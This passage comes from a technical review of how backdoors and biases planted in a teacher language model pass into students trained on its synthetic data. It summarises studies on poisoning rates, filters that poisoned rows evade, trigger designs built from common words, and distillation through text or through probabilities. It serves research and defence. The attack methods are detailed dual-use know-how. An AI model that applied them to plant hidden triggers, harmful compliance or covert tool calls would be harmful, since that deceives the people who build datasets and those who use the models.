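The training data may explain why the bias spread further in the student than in the teacher. The teacher's 10,000 clean examples came from 20 tasks, while the poison came from the student's ten tasks. The teacher could therefore learn that advertisements belong in some tasks and not in others. About 70% of the student's training rows contained advertisements, and it had no clean tasks for contrast. In the targeted version, nine of the student's ten tasks were clean, and the bias stayed within the tenth. The team did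 not test this explanation, for example by adding clean tasks to the student's data.

Other changes also affected how far the bias spread:

- **More poison.** With 75 poisoned examples instead of 50, the student's rate on unseen tasks rose to 43.5%.
- **A less trained student.** A student that started without any instruction training reached 50.6% on unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for one that had already had some.
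- **Logit distillation.** Training on the teacher's probabilities raised the rate on the targeted task by 4.2 points. In the untargeted version, it lowered the rate on unseen tasks from 36.6% to 32.8%.

### Placing the payload inside ordinary answers

Ordinary attacks rarely reach synthetic data, so Liang and colleagues designed a modified attack to do so. Its poisoned examples are normal answers to unrelated questions with the payload added, so the teacher learns to include the payload in all kinds of answers.

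This removes most of the dependence on the prompts. An attacker who can't raise q can still raise f, and then a request for a travel plan can produce an affected row just as well as a question about the planted subject.

The poison still made up 2% of the teacher's training data. With ordinary attacks, at most 1.10% of the synthetic rows contained the planted opinion, false fact or recommendation. With the most infectious version of the modified attack, the rates were 85.64% for the opinion, 62.38% for the false fact and 87.82% for the recommendation, but with the weakest they were only 1.30%, 0.16% and 0.36%.

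The team also applied the modification to the five backdoor methods. Each cell below gives the range across those methods, first for the teacher's attack success rate and then for the infection rate.

| Payload | Ordinary attack | Modified attack | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 85–90% / 0.00–0.12% | 86–93% / 22–67% | 77–85% / 25–60% |
| Negative response | 25–100% / 0.00–0.45% | 19–64% / 53–66% | 72–100% / 61–71% |
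| Refusal | 54–100% / 0.00–0.40% | 28–58% / 26–64% | 70–100% / 35–79% |

These infection rates don't quite measure the behavior itself. For backdoors, the modified attack spreads a written copy of the poisoned prompt and answer, including the trigger, so an affected row may answer the user's question normally and contain the refusal only as a stray passage.

It is unclear why the rates are so high, and Liang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. A model that reproduced its training data in proportion would include the payload in about 2% of its answers, not 60% or more. Chaudhari and colleagues also saw high rates from little poison, but their poisoned examples were the teacher's only training on those tasks, whereas Liang and colleagues took clean and poisoned examples from the same datasets. Liang and colleagues give error bars for only some of the experiments.

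### The cost to the teacher's backdoor

The modified attack usually made the teacher respond less reliably to the trigger. For refusals, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 58% for BadNet, the simplest backdoor, and from 99.5% to 27.5% for CTBA. The teacher may have been trained less on responding to the trigger, since most of its poisoned examples were answers to other questions. Liang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that there seems to be a trade-off between poisoning a model and infecting the data it generates.

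The trade-off did not appear for harmful compliance, where success stayed at about the same level. All five ordinary backdoors had similar success rates for this payload. One possible explanation is that the teachers, which started from a version of Llama 3 without safety training, complied with most harmful requests with or without the trigger.

The mixed version largely avoids the trade-off. Half of its poisoned examples follow the ordinary attack and half follow the modified one. It restored the success rate for refusals to at least 98.5% for four of the five methods, and it had a higher infection rate than the modified attack in 10 of 15 comparisons.

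### What happened to the students

Most of the published figures describe the teacher and its data, not the students. The results for students come from the experiment in which Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models on each other's output. The modified attack's success rate stayed stable or rose over the generations, unlike that of ordinary attacks. The appendix plots these results as curves but has no table of exact rates.

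The team cautions that, with the mixed version, a high success rate in the teacher does not guarantee one in the student, because the student's data contains the payload mainly as text inside unrelated answers. The student therefore gets something like the modified attack alone, which produced weaker backdoors in the teachers. The team leaves keeping the success rate high in both models to future work.

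Some rows that count as affected also contradict or soften the payload, so a student trained on them may learn the correction as well. One answer gives the planted false value of e and then says that the number is actually the value of π. In other rows, the teacher follows the planted opinion about Trump with a reminder to respect different viewpoints.

### Automatic checks

Both teams tested whether filters could find the poisoned examples in the teacher's training data. They did not test the filters on the synthetic rows, so the results are only a rough guide for dataset builders.

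Chaudhari and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity filter removes texts with unusually high scores, but the poisoned answers scored lower on average than the clean ones (7.8 versus 14.1). Detectors for toxic or hurtful language also missed them. A Qwen2 model that rated each answer for bias in general gave poisoned and clean answers about the same scores. The team instead recommends specific rules for each task, such as a ban on suggesting other products in a review summary.

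Liang and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in perplexity within an answer, which might show where someone had inserted the payload. Their filter caught 87.2% of the poisoned examples from a simple version of the attack, but only 29.2% from a version designed to blend in. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the filter would catch about 87 poisoned examples if they came from the simple attack and about 29 if they came from the one designed to blend in. Either way, it would also flag about 666 clean examples.

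Builders might do better by simply counting repeated phrases in the synthetic data. A brand name or sentence that appears in half of the answers would stand out. Counting would not work as well for biases without fixed wording, such as a tendency to set poems in the United States, because each poem could name a different place.

### How many rows a person would have to read

A person can also look for a bias by reading a random sample of rows. If a share p of the rows contain the payload, the number n needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

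n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For three different shares, this gives:

- 50% of rows: 5 rows
- 1% of rows: 299 rows, or about 300
- 0.05% of rows: 5,990 rows, or about 6,000

A reader checking one row per minute would need five minutes for the first, five hours for the second and about 100 hours for the third. An ordinary review would therefore easily find a bias that appears in half of the rows, but would probably miss one that appears in 0.05% of them.

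The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes the payload every time. If the reader notices it only half the time, the number of rows roughly doubles for the two rarer payloads. A single recommendation for a real brand might look innocent, so the reader may need to see it twice before becoming suspicious. That would take about 8, 470 and 9,500 rows for the three payloads.

Reading more rows of the training data won't help if none of them look suspicious. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed social biases to student models through text that appeared harmless. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) propose testing the suspected model instead. They train a small add-on to capture how that model differs from the one it was made from. The add-on exaggerates any hidden preference until it shows in the generated text.

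### Triggered and always-on behavior compared

The table compares an ordinary backdoor with the two kinds of bias. It gives infection rates before cleaning, and the last column combines the untargeted biases with the modified attack.

| | Backdoor with a trigger | Bias on one task | Bias on many kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | 0.00–0.45% in ordinary backdoor tests | About 6.9% if the task is a tenth of the pool | About 2–71% for untargeted biases, 0.2–88% for the modified attack |
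| Dependence on the prompt pool | Very high, apart from false triggers | Very high | Lower, but the rate can still vary greatly by task |
| Random rows for a 95% chance of seeing it | At least about 660 | About 42 | From 2 to about 190 in most tests |
| What the student can learn | The payload together with its trigger | The payload, limited to the task | The payload as a general habit |

The entry in the last row of the table depends on how affected training examples differ from unaffected ones. A trigger or a single task sets the affected examples apart, so the student can learn when to show the payload. When a bias appears on all kinds of prompts, affected and unaffected examples can have very similar prompts. The training data then gives the student little basis for limiting the behavior, and the student may also show it on subjects that never appeared in that data.

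## How many affected rows it takes to change a student

Only the affected rows that survive cleaning reach the student. The earlier example with one million prompts assumed 80% would survive, which left 648 rows with both the trigger and the payload and 799 with the payload alone. The real survival rate r depends on the payload and on how strictly the builder cleans, and it can be far lower.

### What cleaning does to each payload

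Builders often remove the crudest payloads for reasons unrelated to security. WizardLM's rule against short answers containing "sorry" would catch many planted refusals. If the payload is a switch to German, a filter for non-English text, like the one described for the Beam model, would remove most affected rows from an English dataset. Any filter that rates answers for quality should give broken text a low score. But not all builders use such filters. The Amazon researchers' checks on the form of their public data would probably have let fluent refusals and German answers through.

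Slanted opinions and plausible insecure code are harder to remove, because the answers are fluent and on topic. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested how well a strict filter removes planted opinions and a planted line of code in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. For each payload, they replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,002 rows with poisoned ones. They then applied the filter used to create AlpaGasus, a reduced version of Alpaca. With this filter, ChatGPT scores every row and the builder discards those below a threshold. The table converts their published shares into approximate numbers of rows.

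| Payload | Poisoned rows left of 520 | Survival rate (r) | Share of the filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Irrelevant line in Python code | 6 | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 2.6% | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 12% | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 16% | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 20% | 1.14% |

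The filter removed four fifths of the poisoned rows, which praised Biden, but it removed a slightly larger fraction of the ordinary rows, keeping only about 18% of them. The poisoned share of the dataset therefore rose from 1% to 1.14%.

Opinions seem to have survived better when they lowered the quality of the answer less. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers from text-davinci-003, the model that wrote the poisoned rows, on a scale of 1 to 10. Instructions to slant the answers lowered the scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points for the three opinions that survived best and by 1.1 to 2.4 points for the other three. The planted line of code was a pointless print statement, which a reviewer would easily notice. Insecure code that does what the user asked would probably keep a high score and survive more often, but Yan and colleagues did not test it.

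A filter this strict would leave about 4 to 164 of the 810 triggered answers in the million-prompt example, instead of 648.

Filters can also look for rows that are hard for a model to learn. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a model for two passes through a poisoned dataset, then removed the rows with the highest training loss. Discarding 6.3% of the dataset this way removed half of the poisoned rows. After six passes, removing half would have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset, because a model eventually learns the poisoned rows too. These rows had wrong labels, which make the loss unusually high, so the filter might miss a well-written slanted answer.

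### Early results with about a hundred examples

Wan and colleagues were among the first to plant a backdoor through instruction data that covered many tasks. They fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google language models, on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples each. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. With 100 mislabeled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the wrong label to 92.8% of negative texts about Bond, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on.

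Correctly labeled examples also worked, though less well, and a check for wrong labels would not find them. With only genuinely positive texts about Bond, 100 examples produced an error rate of 55.6% and 400 produced 77.6%.

Yan and colleagues used longer, freely written answers, so their experiment is closer to training a student on a teacher's text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26% with 26 poisoned rows, and to 40% with 52 rows, or 0.1% of the data. The planted line of code was harder to learn and began to appear only when 0.5% of the data, or about 260 rows, was poisoned.

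The effect on answers about Biden stopped growing at around 520 rows, where 44.5% of the student's answers were negative. Yan and colleagues attribute the limit to the questions, since some ask for plain facts or Biden's achievements and leave little room for criticism. The teacher, text-davinci-003, was negative about as often (44.0%) when explicitly told to be. If the training questions were similar, fewer than half of the 52 rows may have been visibly negative.

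Both teams kept the dataset size fixed, so adding poisoned rows raised both the number and the share of such rows. Their results can't show which of the two the student responds to.

### Count or share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number and the share of poisoned documents separately. They first tested pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and giving the larger models more data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it, while 100 were not. The attack worked equally well on the smallest model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on the largest, where they made up 0.00016%, a share more than 20 times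 smaller.

Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to a student, because an instruction dataset enters at that stage. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on between 1,000 and 100,000 rows, in a single pass. The payload was compliance with harmful requests. Again, success depended mostly on the number of poisoned rows and very little on how many clean rows surrounded them. The team fitted this formula to the results:

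success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned rows. According to the formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned rows for the same success rate. The team cautions that other formulas could also fit the data.

They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service to switch from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned rows.

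These numbers depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and on the number of passes through the training data. In the 1,000-row German experiment, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned rows needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Wan and colleagues' model mislabeled 21.4% of the Bond texts after two passes and 92.8% after ten.

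Near the threshold, whether the backdoor works can depend on which examples are poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests on LoRA adapters, small add-ons that developers train instead of changing the whole model. The average success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 73% with 20. With 22 examples, some random selections produced an effective backdoor and others did not.

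### Payloads that need more examples

Some behaviors seem to take many more rows to plant. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on data meant to plant a hidden tool call (a request to outside software). A run succeeded if the model made the call in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered here as well, and success showed no steady trend when runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the data.

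The higher threshold may be due to the payload, but the model, training settings and definition of success also differ from those in the other experiments. Yan and colleagues' attack considerably changed the opinions the model expressed about Biden, but it would have failed the 90% standard at every poisoning rate.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested very low poisoning rates for agents, models that can run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then put the models through three further stages of training on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The team gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 tries at each prompt containing a rare string and counted the prompts on which it issued the command at least once:

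- 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned: 20.0% of prompts
- 0.01%: 0.8%
- 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents: 1.4%

Each rate is from a single training run, and the team attributes the slight rise at the lowest rate to noise. The model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The backdoor thus persisted weakly at a very low rate, but these three results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

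This attack differs from a backdoored teacher's dataset because its poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if they were documentation. When Hu and colleagues instead used example conversations, the form a teacher's answers would take, the success rate for the rare string at a poisoning rate of 0.1% fell from an average of 10.5% to 0.0%. But the effect of those conversations had to last through later clean training. A student trains on the teacher's answers during fine-tuning, where far fewer examples have been enough.

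| Experiment | Stage poisoned | Payload | Poisoned examples and result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Positive label | 100 for 92.8% wrong labels | Not separated |
| Yan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Negative opinion | 52 for 40% negative answers | Not separated |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 worked, 100 did not | Count |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | Count |
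| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | None below 750, common from about 1,000 | Count |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful command | 2,500 for 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries | Not separated |

### When the student learns the condition

Extra clean rows probably do little to weaken a backdoor because they rarely contain the trigger. A million recipes and algebra problems don't contradict the rule that a certain string leads to a refusal. Clean rows that contain the trigger should have a much larger effect, and Yan and colleagues found that they do. They kept the number of poisoned rows at about 260 and varied the number of normal answers on the same subject.

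| Normal rows on the subject | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The zero for Biden is approximate because Alpaca has seven instructions that mention him. When the rows containing the trigger were half poisoned and half normal, both effects fell by about half. The effects therefore depend heavily on the poison's share of the rows that contain the trigger and very little on its share of the whole dataset.

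This makes a mixed dataset safer than one from a single teacher. Suppose 720 rows contain the trigger. If the backdoored teacher wrote all of them and responds to the trigger 90% of the time, 648 show the payload and 72 don't. If it wrote only a third and clean models wrote the rest, 216 show the payload and 504 contain normal responses. The ratio of normal to affected rows is then more than two to one, slightly higher than in the last row of the table.

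Clean rows without the trigger limit how far the behavior spreads beyond it. After Yan and colleagues' student learned to criticize Biden, its negative answers rose by only 1.5 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 for Donald Trump. The student that learned to criticize OpenAI became 66 points more negative about OpenAI and 5.3 points more negative about DeepMind. Clean examples also kept the behavior tied to its trigger in the *SilentCall* experiments, where the backdoor stopped being hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

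Souly and colleagues made the condition especially easy to learn by matching each harmful request that contained the trigger and received a compliant answer with one that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. One model trained on 100 such pairs and 800 harmless rows complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. It refused 93% of the time when a request contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

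Affected rows without the trigger can instead teach the payload as a general habit, as Chaudhari and colleagues' untargeted advertisements did, but those filled about 70% of the student's rows. The 799 untriggered rows in the million-prompt example teach it much more weakly. If cleaning removes a fifth of all rows, they are mixed with about 798,000 normal answers to similar prompts. A student that reproduced its data in proportion would show the payload on about one ordinary prompt in a thousand, the same as the teacher's false trigger rate. Models can produce a payload far more often than it appears in their training data, as Liang and colleagues' modified attack shows, but there it was in 2% of the training examples, compared with 0.1% here.

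Yan and colleagues also gave text-davinci-003 the same hidden instructions for 520 random Alpaca prompts instead of prompts on the planted subject. The student's negative answers about Biden rose to only 10.5%, compared with 44.5% in the main attack, and the planted line of code never appeared. Few random prompts give a reason to mention Biden or write Python, though, so most of text-davinci-003's answers probably didn't contain the payload.

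The prompts that falsely trigger the backdoor may also share a feature. Suppose the trigger is a politician's full name, and all 799 affected rows come from 4,000 prompts that contain only the first name. The payload would then appear in about 20% of the student's training rows with that first name, and the student could learn the first name as a second, weaker trigger.

### Comparing the thresholds with 648 and 799 rows

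Based on these results, 648 triggered rows would probably be enough to pass on a slanted opinion or a switch of language. That is at least seven times the 50 to 90 rows that GPT-3.5 needed, but no hidden tool call took hold with fewer than 750. The cleaned dataset would have about 800,000 rows, eight times as many as the largest fine-tuning set that Souly and colleagues tested. Their formula predicts that the larger dataset would raise the required number of triggered rows by only about one, but nobody has checked it at that size.

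The 799 untriggered rows shouldn't be added to the 648, because the thresholds apply to examples in which a trigger predicts the payload. Counting all 1,447 affected rows would wrongly suggest that the dataset had passed the threshold for hidden tool calls.

A random tenth of the dataset would contain about 65 triggered rows, which is within the range where the German backdoor took hold. The share of triggered rows would stay the same, but the smaller number could keep a student trained on that sample from learning the behavior reliably.

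The comparison is uncertain partly because planted examples may be more consistent than a teacher's answers. Attackers write planted examples with the same trigger and a clear payload each time. A backdoored teacher may word its refusals in many different ways, or criticize mildly in one answer and harshly in the next. Such variation could raise the number of rows it takes to change a student. But Yan and colleagues' poisoned answers probably varied too, since another model wrote them and seems to have followed the hidden instruction only part of the time.

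Accidental triggers are also scattered over many subjects and kinds of request, which may help a student apply the behavior more widely, at least if the trigger is always the same phrase. Wan and colleagues tested this with a payload that was a useless answer to any task. They divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of training tasks and measured how far scores on new tasks fell when the trigger appeared. With all the poison in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With the same number of examples spread over 36 tasks, they fell by 43 to 46 points. A topic that appears under many names may be harder to learn than a fixed phrase. If many of the 648 rows are near-copies of each other, the student also sees far fewer than 648 distinct contexts.

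Later training can undo part of the effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned rows at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean rows afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, 100 rows of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%. But those rows directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload would include such rows only by luck.

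## Whether a backdoor passes when no row contains the trigger

If none of the prompts used to build a dataset contains the trigger, and the backdoored teacher never shows the payload without it, every answer in the dataset could have come from a clean model. The student might still learn something about the backdoor, because planting it may have slightly changed how the teacher answers ordinary prompts.

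Let p_b(y | x) be the probability that the backdoored teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and p_c(y | x) the probability for a clean copy of the same model. The backdoor can reach the student only if:

p_b(y | x) ≠ p_c(y | x) for at least some prompts x in the pool

If a backdoored teacher and a clean copy had identical probabilities on every prompt in the pool, the student would get the same training from either one. Real backdoored teachers probably never match a clean copy this closely, since fine-tuning changes a model's answers to some degree on every prompt. It is harder to tell whether the difference is related to the payload, and whether it appears in the written answers or only in the probabilities.

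### Six older backdoors that did not pass

De Muri and colleagues distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean Llama 2 student, using Alpaca's prompts. The students matched the teacher's logits instead of training on its text. Every backdoor was designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Each cell below gives the compliance rate without the trigger, then the rate with it.

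| Backdoor | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2.7% / 23.3% | 3.0% / 0.7% |
| MTBA | 5.0% / 10.3% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
| CTBA | 5.3% / 36.7% | 4.3% / 3.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.7% / 21.0% | 3.7% / 5.7% |
| VPI | 3.3% / 19.3% | 2.0% / 5.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 12.7% / 93.3% | 1.3% / 2.0% |

The trigger raised a student's compliance rate by at most three percentage points, or about nine of the 300 test requests. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so they had little to pass on. The sixth teacher is a better test because it complied with 93.3% of triggered requests. Its student complied with only 2.0%.

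De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of trigger. Attackers usually pick words that rarely occur in ordinary prompts, so the teacher's probabilities on those prompts contain almost no information about the backdoor.

### A trigger made of common words

To test this explanation, the team built a trigger from three words that are each common in the prompts but rarely occur together. The teacher learned to produce the payload when all three were present. Its training data included no normal answers to prompts with only one or two of the words, so training did little to prevent it from responding to a partial match. A single word can therefore make the payload slightly more likely without changing the answer the teacher writes.

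In a simple model, a student could learn the full trigger from its individual words. Suppose the payload is answering in French, and each trigger word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a French answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of answering in French.

| Trigger words in the prompt | Log-odds of a French answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | −5.3 | 0.5% |
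| 2 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 89% |

A student trained on the teacher's probabilities could learn from one-word prompts that each trigger word adds 3.7 to the log-odds of a French answer. If it applied all three increases to a prompt containing all three words, it would answer in French 89% of the time, even if it had never seen the words together.

The written answers would contain much less of this information. De Muri and colleagues sampled the teacher's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which would lower the 0.5% to about 0.05% if it applies to the first token of the answer. The three words in the trigger they designed for Alpaca occur in about 4,600, 5,400 and 3,800 instructions, so at most about 13,500 rows contain any of them. If each of these rows had exactly one trigger word, about seven would have a French answer, whereas the increase would appear in the teacher's probabilities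 for every row.

The team's own test supports this account. They removed from Alpaca every row that contained a trigger word, then gradually put those rows back. The more of these rows the student's data contained, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from rows with exactly one of the trigger words, probably because these were by far the most common. A one-word trigger transferred poorly.

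### Results for different pairs of models

The next table shows the results for the three-word trigger, with both the trigger words and the student's prompts taken from Alpaca. Each cell again gives the rate without the trigger, then the rate with it.

| Teacher and student | Harmful compliance, teacher | Harmful compliance, student | French, teacher | French, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% / 99.0% | 1.9% / 23.9% | 4.4% / 92.1% | 1.9% / 62.8% |
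| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | 4.3% / 98.4% | 45.3% / 63.3% | 2.8% / 82.9% | 1.7% / 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 7B | 3.1% / 96.3% | 5.1% / 25.3% | 4.1% / 89.8% | 1.9% / 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% / 98.1% | 21.1% / 20.7% | 4.1% / 89.8% | 3.3% / 68.6% |

The French backdoor transferred to all four students together with its trigger condition. Two of the students have identical French rates, which may be a copying error in the paper. The results for harmful compliance are less clear. The Qwen student complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, so it had become harmful in general, and the trigger raised that rate further. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student's compliance.

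These two students may have learned the hidden behavior without its trigger, or distillation may have weakened their safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training by itself. Llama 3.2 distilled from a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca and about 20% after training on mathematics. The paper gives no such comparison for Qwen or Mistral, so the share of the 45.3% that came from the backdoor is unknown.

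The learning rate also had a large effect. The Llama 3.2 student complied with 23.9% of triggered requests at the normal rate and 78.9% at five times that rate. But the higher rate lowered the student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60% to 38%.

### How hidden the French backdoor was

The data behind the French results did contain the full trigger, since all three words occur together in 128 Alpaca instructions. If the teacher answered these in French as often as it did in the test, about 118 of them would have French answers. That is more than the 50 to 90 rows that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 switch to German. But the teacher may have responded less often to the words in natural sentences, since its poisoned examples had them inserted at random places. Rows with only one of the words mattered most, which also suggests that the 128 rows were not the main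 cause.

False triggers are a larger problem. Without the trigger, the Llama 3.1 teacher answered in French 4.4% of the time on real user conversations. At that rate, about 2,300 of Alpaca's 52,000 rows would have French answers, and a reader checking 100 random rows would almost certainly find one. The rate on Alpaca's simpler prompts could be lower. But the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those same answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hidden probabilities from that of the visible French. De Muri and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at a 2026 conference, adding a study of cases where the transfer fails and of possible defenses.

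Others had already built backdoors that transfer between simpler models. Cheng and colleagues (2024) did so for text classifiers, assuming the attacker knew the student's training data. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in image classifiers that stays inactive in the teacher but becomes active in the student. Testing such a teacher would give no assurance about its students.

### The same prompts with text and with probabilities

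Mansurov and colleagues compared training on a teacher's written answers with training on its token probabilities, using the same prompts for both. Their teachers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a model they call Gemma-4B, learned to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students of the same size and smaller ones then learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens. The prompts were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a collection of instructions written by people, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers, which made four training setups in all.

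The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. The table gives the range of the four students' refusal rates on triggered prompts.

| Trigger | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Logits, numbers | Logits, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 1.0–3.5% | 0.0–2.5% | 5.5–10.5% | 11.0–41.5% |
| Three common words | 0.0–2.0% | 0.0–3.0% | 2.0–9.0% | 19.0–85.5% |
| Either of two five-digit numbers | 1.0–5.5% | 0.0–2.5% | 6.5–35.0% | 6.5–46.0% |
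| Average | 2.1% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |

Students trained on text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for the same models before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.47%. The highest rate, 85.5%, came from the larger Gemma student with the common-word trigger. That student refused only 4% of prompts without the trigger, so it had learned to link refusal to the trigger.

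The students trained on text used the same Dolly prompts, so they should have learned to refuse too if many of those prompts had contained all three common words. Their low refusal rates suggest that the probabilities passed on the backdoor without many triggered rows.

The results for Gemma also suggest that the prompts need to share something with the trigger. With probabilities from number lists, the two Gemma students refused 2.0% and 2.5% of prompts containing the common words, but between 7.5% and 35.0% of prompts containing one of the five-digit numbers. The Qwen students showed no such clear difference.

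### How much the zero result for text can rule out

The team ran most of the experiments only once, so differences between individual students may be due to chance. Each test also seems to have used only 200 prompts, since all the rates are multiples of 0.5%. That is enough to reliably detect a rise from 2% to about 8%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 prompts. Across all 32 tests of students trained on text, however, even an average rise of one percentage point would have been hard to miss.

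A more important limit is the size of the datasets. If a partial trigger changes one written answer in 1,900, as in the French example, 3,000 rows would contain one or two such answers at most, while one million rows could contain several hundred. A small text dataset did not pass on these backdoors in the experiment, but a much larger one could if the teacher sometimes responded to parts of the trigger.

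### A disagreement about rare triggers

Mansurov and colleagues describe De Muri and colleagues' experiments as distillation on text, but De Muri and colleagues report that their students matched logits. That means both teams used the same kind of distillation, yet they got different results with a rare trigger word. De Muri and colleagues' BadNet student complied with 0.7% of triggered requests, while Mansurov and colleagues' students refused 11.0% to 41.5% of prompts containing an invented trigger word.

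Differences between the teachers may explain much of this. The BadNet teacher responded to only 23.3% of triggered requests, while the refusal teachers, whose training data was half poisoned, refused at least 98.5%. Refusing is also easier to pass on, because a safety-trained student can already do it. A general increase in the probability of refusing can show up on any prompt, whereas compliance with harmful requests can't appear in an answer to a harmless question.

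It is less obvious how a student could learn to respond to an invented word that was not in its data. It may have learned to refuse any prompt that contains something out of place. The original models answered the same triggered prompts almost every time, so the students did learn to refuse them from their teachers. But the team tested only prompts with the right trigger and prompts with none, not prompts with other invented words, so we can't tell whether the students learned the teacher's condition or a much broader one.

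The refusals fit the broader explanation. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student explicitly treated the trigger as a mistake in 14 of its 60 refusals to the invented word and the two numbers. When asked for the best countries to visit, for example, it took an inserted number for a mistyped year and declined to answer. Students of the common-word teacher often said they didn't understand the question, which the three inserted words had made ungrammatical.

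The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence and repeated it almost word for word, so the team first used an ordinary test for the backdoor, searching the students' answers for that sentence. The search found nothing for any student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts, because the students worded their refusals differently. The team then had another language model judge whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human reviewers on 98% of 50 answers. A builder who searches for the exact wording of a known payload could therefore wrongly conclude that a student is clean.

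### Benchmark knowledge that passed through text

The same team found that a different hidden property did pass through text. They trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, then distilled them using the same kinds of prompts and no GPQA questions. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on the teacher's number lists and to 31.1% after training on its answers to Dolly prompts. Students trained on the probabilities scored 28.2% and 31.1% respectively, so the text was at least as effective.

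The evidence from GPQA is weaker than these averages suggest. The test has 198 questions, and the smallest Qwen student also improved when it learned from number lists written by a clean teacher. It gained only 1.5 points more, or three questions, from the teacher trained on GPQA. With Dolly prompts, the difference was five points, or ten questions.

The result is clearer for the same student on a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. The student scored 56.3% after learning from the number lists of a teacher trained on ARC questions, and 47.4% after learning from a clean teacher's lists. The teachers had not seen the test questions, so the student gained skill at this kind of question rather than memorized answers. Part of the gain may have come from the habit of choosing a single letter, which was all the ARC-trained teachers had practiced.

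### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated text, an effect they named subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists then names the owl as its favorite animal more often, although the lists never mention animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the two models must start from the same base model.

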